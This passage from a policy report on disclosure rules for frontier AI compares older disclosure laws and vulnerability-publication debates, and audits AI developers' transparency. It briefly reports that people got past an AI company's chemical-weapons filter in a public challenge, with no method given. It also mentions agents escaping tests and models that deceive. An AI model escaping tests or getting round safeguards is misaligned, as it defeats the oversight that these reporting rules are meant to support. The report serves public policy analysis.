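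Much of that secrecy is unnecessary. Instructions for defeating a safeguard should stay with the AI Office. But few attackers would benefit from knowing that a company had filed its model report on time, or that officials had found the report inadequate.

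## Natural experiments: older disclosure laws in other industries

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they change what developers do. California's has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and economists have measured the effects of some of them.

The best studies rely on natural experiments, in which a law applies to some companies but not others, or applies to them at different times. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at companies the law covers and by 8% at similar companies it doesn't. The law may explain the 12-point difference, provided that injuries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Most disputes about these studies are about whether that condition holds.

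### Less pollution on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory shows why a comparison group matters. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each factory. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

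In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) judged the evidence on the inventory's real effects mixed and hard to attribute to the law. They pointed out that there are no figures from before the inventory, so researchers could study only the reaction to the first numbers or the trend afterward. Releases may already have been falling because of other environmental laws. Some of the fall may also reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can lower its total by changing a formula or by reclassifying waste as recycling.

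California's annual incident summaries will have the same problem. If the number of reported incidents falls, the models may have become safer, or companies may be interpreting "incident" more narrowly.

### Putting mine accidents in front of investors

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, produced a much cleaner test. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly companies that sell shares to the public, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file. Because the safety records were already public elsewhere, the comparison isolates the effect of making them more prominent.

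Safety improved more at the mines whose owners had to file. In the working paper, which covered 151 registered owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to other mines and injuries fell by 13%, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Mine owners report injuries themselves, but government inspectors issue the citations, so the improvement probably wasn't just underreporting. Labor productivity also fell, which suggests that the extra safety cost the companies money.

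Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that when a company disclosed an "imminent danger" order from inspectors, it lost 0.39% of its value on average, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion.

The main weakness is that publicly traded companies differ from other mine owners, and 2010 was an unusual year for them. That April, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was publicly traded, and Congress passed the disclosure rule three months later. Publicly traded companies might have become more careful after the disaster even without the rule.

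Still, the result suggests a cheap reform for AI. Legislators could require publicly traded developers to include safety incidents in their financial reports, even if the incidents are already public. Most investors would see an incident such as the theft of a model as bad news.

### Fracking and the neighbors

Fracking extracts oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into deep rock. Between 2010 and 2015, American states began to require operators to disclose the location of each new well, who ran it and which chemicals they used. Bonetti and colleagues compared rivers and lakes in areas with fracking to those in nearby areas without it, before and after each state's law. Their 325,351 measurements were taken in 16 states between 2006 and 2019, and none came from the operators' disclosures.

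Concentrations of four salts common in fracking wastewater fell by 9% to 14% after the disclosure laws took effect, although the fall in one of them, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. Areas with only conventional drilling, which the laws did not cover, showed no significant fall. New fracking wells usually cause a spike in salt three to six months after drilling starts, and this spike shrank by 22%. Spills became less likely while the number of new wells fell only slightly, so the improvement came mostly from operators drilling more carefully.

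The laws did not require operators to disclose wastewater spills, which cause most of the pollution. Operators have to list only the chemicals they put into the well, and every state lets them withhold chemical names as trade secrets. People could still learn from the forms who was drilling near them, and with what. Local news coverage, protests and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups all rose soon afterward. The water improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group.

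This is probably the best evidence that partial, redacted disclosures are more than paperwork. They can work by drawing attention to a company, even if they leave out the most important fact.

Bonetti and colleagues could not assign the laws to states at random. States chose when to act, and some introduced other drilling rules in the same years. The researchers controlled for those rules and found no sign that the timing of the laws explained the result. The top of the range was 17% in an earlier draft (2023), so the exact figure depends somewhat on the method. Earlier work had found the salts at concentrations well below toxic limits, so the benefit to human health is uncertain.

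### The restaurant grades that did not prevent food poisoning

For years the most celebrated success of mandatory disclosure was a letter in a restaurant window. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display a grade from their health inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. (Cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and most soon did.)

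Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants began receiving hygiene grades. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Afterward, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

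The hospital result became famous. Fung and colleagues used the Los Angeles grades as a model for disclosure policy, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced their own. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the grades had probably not caused the fall in hospitalizations for food poisoning. Ho and colleagues had wanted to run a randomized trial of grading in Seattle, but found that these hospitalizations varied too erratically there to reveal even a 20% effect. They then reexamined the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had looked so clear.

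Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used records going back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety practices. The outbreak had not reached Northern California, so a comparison with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

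Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. It had almost the same number of reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people, and a steeper fall in the year Los Angeles introduced them:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles grades begin) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
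| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found much the same "effect" there. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected an error in how the model handled trends, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, confirmed that hospitalizations in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that its hospitalizations had been falling since 1994. The supposed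 effect also appeared in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's about 20,000 restaurants, so the outbreak is by far the better explanation.

Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably cared about the grades. But the hospital records were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that inspectors had not simply become more generous. Ho's earlier research on restaurant inspections in other cities gives some reason to suspect that they had. It found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure rules. Published safety scores for AI models deserve at least as much suspicion, because the developer usually both chooses the test and marks it.

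### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Hospital report cards had worse results. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record, so turning away frail patients was an easy way to improve a score.

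*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. It measured how sick patients were before surgery by their hospital stays and spending in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily refuse, did not. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

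This harmed the sickest patients. Among heart attack patients who had been hospitalized the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Healthier patients got more bypass operations but gained little from them, and hospital spending rose.

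After report cards were introduced, the death rate among bypass patients in the year after admission fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to surgeons choosing patients who were more likely to live. Earlier researchers had looked only at bypass patients and concluded that report cards improved care.

They also found a benefit, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. They studied at most the first four years, so they could not tell whether poorly performing surgeons would eventually improve or quit. As a remedy, they suggested reporting on all patients with a given illness, whether or not a surgeon agreed to operate.

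AI developers can similarly select what they report on. Since California requires public reports only on released models, a company can keep its most worrying model for internal use and publish good results for the rest. Applied to AI, Dranove and colleagues' remedy would mean reporting on every model above a certain size, released or not.

### Crash reports from automated cars

The United States already requires incident reports for one kind of AI system. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers self-driving vehicles and "Level 2" cars, which steer and brake while a human supervises.

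The trigger is usefully concrete. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag or hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, and it can't leave out a crash because the system switched itself off a second before impact. SB 53's clause on deceptive models leaves far more room for argument.

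Even so, the data are hard to compare across companies. In the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported Level 2 crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA's figures also omit how many miles each company's cars drove with the system on, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them.

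Redactions make the reports even less useful. Companies can claim confidentiality for the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. For years Tesla withheld its crash descriptions, so readers could count its crashes but often couldn't tell what the car had done. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its descriptions during that time.

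A company can also leave the worst part of an incident out of its report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. That incident had a victim and a video, but when an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the only record may be one the developer keeps.

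NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in April 2025, as part of a package that the law firm Sidley described in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car was towed. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that officials had cut the requirements without dealing with underreporting.

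It is unclear whether the order has made cars safer. It applied to the whole industry at once, and there were no comparable crash records from before it, so researchers have no comparison group or baseline. NHTSA can use the reports to decide what to investigate, which is valuable, but that doesn't show that manufacturers changed their designs.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The mine and fracking laws shared two advantages. Each produced the same kind of information about many similar sites, and in each case someone could punish a company for a bad record. Investors could sell a mine owner's shares, and neighbors could threaten a driller's permission to operate.

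These advantages are not enough on their own. Surgeons' report cards also had a standard measure, comparable hospitals and patients who could go elsewhere, but they still harmed the sickest people because surgeons could easily improve their scores without improving their work. Mine owners have less room to do this, since getting fewer citations from federal inspectors mostly requires running a safer mine.

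Frontier AI lacks a standard measure of safety because the state laws let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. Legislators could impose a single score, but developers would then have a strong reason to train their models to do well on it. Leslie raised a similar concern when the restaurant grades still looked successful, warning that health insurers might change their behavior to earn the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford GSB, 2005). Counts of failures that outsiders can confirm, such as break-ins at other companies, would be harder to manipulate than test scores.

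There are also very few frontier developers, so a journalist or regulator can follow all of them closely. But the small number makes the laws' effects nearly impossible to measure. The three states' laws start on different dates, which would normally make a good natural experiment, except that the same few companies operate in all three states. That leaves no comparison group of similar developers unaffected by the laws.

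The rarity of catastrophes is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a law cuts some kind of accident by 13%, as the mine study found for injuries. Even if nothing else changed, distinguishing that drop clearly from chance would take about 440 accidents before the law and a similar period of observation after it. Regulators can't wait for that many AI catastrophes. They could instead count smaller failures, such as an agent escaping a test or someone getting around a safeguard, much as NHTSA counts air bags. They would also need to know how much each company uses its models, or the busiest and most watchful companies would look the worst. And a developer might become very good at preventing small failures without reducing the chance of a huge one.

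Fracking is the most encouraging precedent for AI disclosure because public pressure worked even though, as with AI, the harm was spread out and outsiders could rarely prove which company had caused it. But people who live near a well have a personal reason to watch it, and they know where to protest. Frontier models have no equivalent group of local residents, so regulators, business customers and reporters would have to do much of the monitoring and apply much of the pressure.

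## Historical cases: when published information helped attackers

A description of a flaw in widely used software can be very useful to criminals, unlike a list of the chemicals in a gas well. Economists have measured the effects of publishing such descriptions. The effects depend a good deal on how much the publisher reveals. Announcing that a product has a flaw, or that a safeguard has failed, lets customers protect themselves and puts pressure on the maker. Publishing the method of attack has the same benefits but also saves attackers work.

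### Software flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws as soon as they find them. Supporters say that vendors, the companies or groups that maintain the software, otherwise leave flaws unrepaired. Opponents say that immediate publication helps attackers before anyone can install a defense.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested the supporters' claim that disclosure prompts vendors to patch in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They used records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects released patches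 faster than makers of closed software.

Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues thought the center's close contact with vendors and its analysis of each flaw might explain the difference, so a competent intermediary may speed up repairs, as public pressure does.

These figures are observational, because the people who found the flaws decided when to publish them. Someone who gets a prompt reply from a vendor has a reason to keep quiet while the vendor works on a fix. That would leave the slowest vendors overrepresented among the public flaws and make disclosure look less effective than it is. But simple flaws may be easier both to publish and to fix, which would have the opposite effect.

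Opponents of disclosure are right that it can help attackers. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues counted attacks on "honeypots", computers that researchers connect to the internet to attract attacks. Attacks became more frequent after disclosure, then declined over time. In a later study, Arora and two colleagues found that releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw also set off a spike in attacks. Attackers can compare the software before and after the patch to work out what the vendor fixed, then attack customers who haven't installed it.

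Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, studied how attackers gradually take up a new technique. They compared flaws published in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels, which give the vendor time to prepare. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and made attacks spread faster. In the journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), the total volume of attacks stayed about the same, so full disclosure mainly moved attacks earlier. Earlier attacks still do harm, because the fewest customers have protection in the first days.

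### A deadline before publication

Most security researchers now practice coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately and give the vendor a set time to fix it before they publish. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of a deadline for publishing a software flaw. In the model, a vendor with no deadline patches too slowly because its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. A shorter deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

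As an invented example, suppose a repair that takes *t* days costs the vendor $900,000/*t*, so a faster repair costs more. Until the patch arrives, attacks cost customers $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $4,000 a day once it is public. The vendor must compensate customers for a quarter of their losses.

| When the finder publishes | Day of the patch | Cost of the repair | Losses from attacks | Total |
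|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| After 45 days | 45 | $20,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 |
| After 30 days | 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| At once | 30 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

If the flaw stays secret, each day of delay costs the vendor $250, and finishing the patch before day 60 would cost more than that per day saved. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs the vendor $1,000, so it is worth finishing by day 30. Immediate publication produces a patch no sooner than a 30-day deadline does, but attacks do four times as much damage before the patch is ready.

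The argument depends on the vendor being able to fix the flaw. If it can't, the deadline passes and publication only helps attackers, as with the master keys that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the disclosure deadline expires. It withholds the technical details, so attackers learn little more than which product to examine. Customers know to expect a fix and can complain if none arrives. In July 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, joined other agencies in publishing guidance on setting up a coordinated disclosure program.

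### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

A 1990 US law made plants that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals describe their worst possible accident. Each plant had to estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. The plans were due in June 1999, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to put them all on the internet.

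The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use a national database of leak scenarios to rank plants by the number of people at risk. The scenarios would have created what Bostrom called an attention hazard by showing an attacker which of some 15,000 sites to choose, even though they did not explain how to cause a leak.

The EPA dropped its plan to post the scenarios, but anyone could still have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for a year while the government studied the question. The Justice Department concluded that putting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism, while the EPA concluded that public access would encourage companies to prevent accidents.

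Under the compromise that followed in 2000, people could read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. They could take notes but not make copies. Each reader could see the files of 10 plants a month, plus those of any plant near their home or workplace. The limit was a sensible way to serve neighbors, who need only one file, while hindering anyone compiling a list of targets, who would need thousands. But few people will travel to a federal office to read about a plant, so the EPA probably lost much of the public pressure it had hoped for.

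The EPA at first kept plants' accident histories online. Residents could use these to see which plants had failed before, but the histories did not estimate how many people a future failure could kill. The EPA removed the histories as well after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Nobody has shown that a plant's published worst-case scenario helped a terrorist, or that restricting access to these scenarios stopped one. In December 1999 the FBI arrested two men over a plot to blow up two giant propane tanks near Sacramento. The tanks were a local landmark, so the plotters had little need for a database to find them. The benefit of publishing the scenarios is also unproven, because the government restricted them before anyone could measure whether publication made plants safer.

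### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his results to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

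That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not forbid publication. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild birds.

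Nobody found a way to share the details only with qualified laboratories. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and then stop the details from spreading further. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It had learned, among other things, that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than it had thought. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised paper abroad. Both papers were published by the end of June.

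The authorities delayed publication of the method by a few months and withheld nothing permanently. News coverage of the dispute spread the idea that a flu virus with a very high death rate could become airborne far more widely than two technical papers would have.

No one is known to have misused the papers. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people have both the skill and the wish to make such a virus, and a single misuse could be catastrophic. Laboratories have since checked wild viruses for the published mutations, but scientists still disagree about how well these mutations predict a pandemic.

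The board reviewed the papers only after the work was finished, when the laboratories, reviewers and editors all had the details and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. If the researchers had been required to report their plans to a regulator in confidence, the debate could have started before there were results to leak.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made a similar choice about its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so it released only a small version, along with a research paper. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. No official or outside board took part in the decision.

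Unlike the biosecurity board, OpenAI described its method fairly openly and held back the full model, which gave it only a short lead. In August two graduates of Brown University announced that they had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the smaller models may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay did give outside researchers time to study the smaller models.

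Staged release works better when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer can then cut off a customer who misuses it. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It planned a broad release but would at first offer the most powerful cyber capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

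### What developers leave out of test results

Developers usually publish the scores from dangerous-capability tests but withhold the questions. In 2025, Anthropic reported on a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans. The makers of the virology test on which o3 beat most experts also keep its questions private. Secrecy also stops developers from training models on the answers, which would make later scores meaningless.

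If a developer withholds the questions, outsiders can't judge whether they were hard enough or whether the graders were fair. The developer can still publish how many people took part, who graded them and what score would have triggered stronger safeguards, none of which helps anyone build a weapon. The grounds for redaction in the American state laws seem unlikely to cover the number of volunteers.

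Details from cyber tests often need to stay secret only temporarily. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer can publish the details once the vendor has fixed it and users have updated. A laboratory technique for making a pathogen more dangerous can't be patched, so its details may need to stay secret indefinitely. A law that set the same time limit for every redaction would not suit both cases.

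Developers can also report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new filter meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The company reported that four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a single method that worked on every level. Customers and regulators learned from the report how strong the filter was.

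### AI and the codes that protect the internet

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so engineers are moving to "post-quantum" standards built on different ones, mainly involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in both old and new systems, and the models' developers disclosed them in three quite different ways.

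In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explained that anyone could run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. For subtler results, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right thing. Green also said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026).

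In November Anthropic shared its findings on lattices privately with several cryptographers before publishing them. Rumors started anyway, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. One cause was the website of a new expert group, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. People took the existence of a group for handling bad news as proof that the news was terrible. Anthropic published on November 30. The experts could examine the method, and they quickly settled the matter by finding no practical threat to the standards.

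The third case concerns cryptography already in use, and the developers have kept the method secret. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

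The warning also led some readers to worry about the wrong encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to Anthropic's work on lattices, which are the basis of the standards the NSA wanted everyone to adopt. A reader could reasonably have decided to wait for better standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI corrected this on December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They did not name the affected systems, so bitcoin owners, for example, still can't tell whether the mathematics behind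 its signatures is sound.

Keeping the method secret was probably right. Defenders don't need it, because the remedy is to move to the new standards whatever the weakness is. Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their moves after the warning. But the government could have said on December 2 that the new standards were unaffected, which would have spared defenders three days of confusion while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

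The companies seem to have told the government voluntarily. SB 53 would not have required an incident report, because the discoveries don't meet its definition of a critical safety incident. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had gone on since the summer, that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions were sensible.

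The companies' statement did not mention a pause in research either. In The Jerusalem Post's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters' anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

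The NSA has the expertise for that role, but it also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and can use a weakness for as long as its targets don't know about it. A rule that gives the NSA the first look should therefore set a deadline for it to warn the public, as coordinated disclosure does for software vendors.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted secrecy about the findings but opposed slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it. She welcomed coordination with security agencies and agreed that dangerous discoveries need careful handling while defenders prepare. But she argued that people come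 to trust codes because they survive attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Yang Liang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and US federal agencies have until 2030. If the estimates are even roughly right, secrecy will end well before the repairs are finished.

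## Document audits: what AI developers have published

Anyone can compare a published document with a list of what it should contain. Researchers have scored AI developers this way since 2023, and their scores are the best record of what companies disclosed before the law required it. However, a high score doesn't show that a company follows what it published.

### The Transparency Index

The longest-running scorecard began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Researchers asked 100 questions about each of ten developers, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its model, and gave a point for each satisfactory disclosure. The questions cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 37. It rose to 58 in the 2024 edition, which the California Report cited, then fell to 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency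 Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

The fall is smaller than it looks. The researchers wrote 55 new questions for 2025 and made several old ones stricter. They also added companies, and only seven developers prepared their own reports, down from 14. Companies that did so scored about twice as high as those for which the researchers had to search public sources. Six developers appear in all three editions:

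| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The average for these six fell from 54 to 43 between the last two editions. Harder questions probably explain part of the drop, but some companies also withdrew information they had given before. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

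Companies disclosed least about training data, compute and how people use their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggested that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability results help sell a model, while risk results can lead to lawsuits. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask about a model's risks because they take on some of them when they build on it.

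A high score doesn't show that a model is safe, because every question counts equally. A developer gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing its risk tests. IBM's near-perfect score is also little evidence of whether a frontier developer could match it. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, so it had far less to hide from rivals, and probably far less danger to report, than a frontier developer.

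### Grading the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, on which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security without disclosing it, but this method can't distinguish them from companies with none.

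The Transparency Index later showed that much of this nondisclosure was unnecessary. In 2025, eight of its 13 companies described their measures against theft, some at the researchers' request. Wan and colleagues judged that descriptions at that level of detail do little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason to withhold other information, both published such descriptions.

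The most detailed grading of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

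The companies lost many points for vague wording. They often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" don't set a measurable limit. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a framework can score well and still fail to protect anyone. They gave credit for having a threshold, even if it was set too high to catch a dangerous model. They also assumed that companies would keep their promises. In its framework, xAI promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version,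 published in August, left them out.

The broadest grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to grade each company in up to six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Average grades ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No company scored above a D+ in the area that covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

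The institute acknowledged that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are true. A better grade can also partly reflect agreement with the institute's own views, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

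The three scorecards agree more about the extremes than about the middle:

| Developer | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F |

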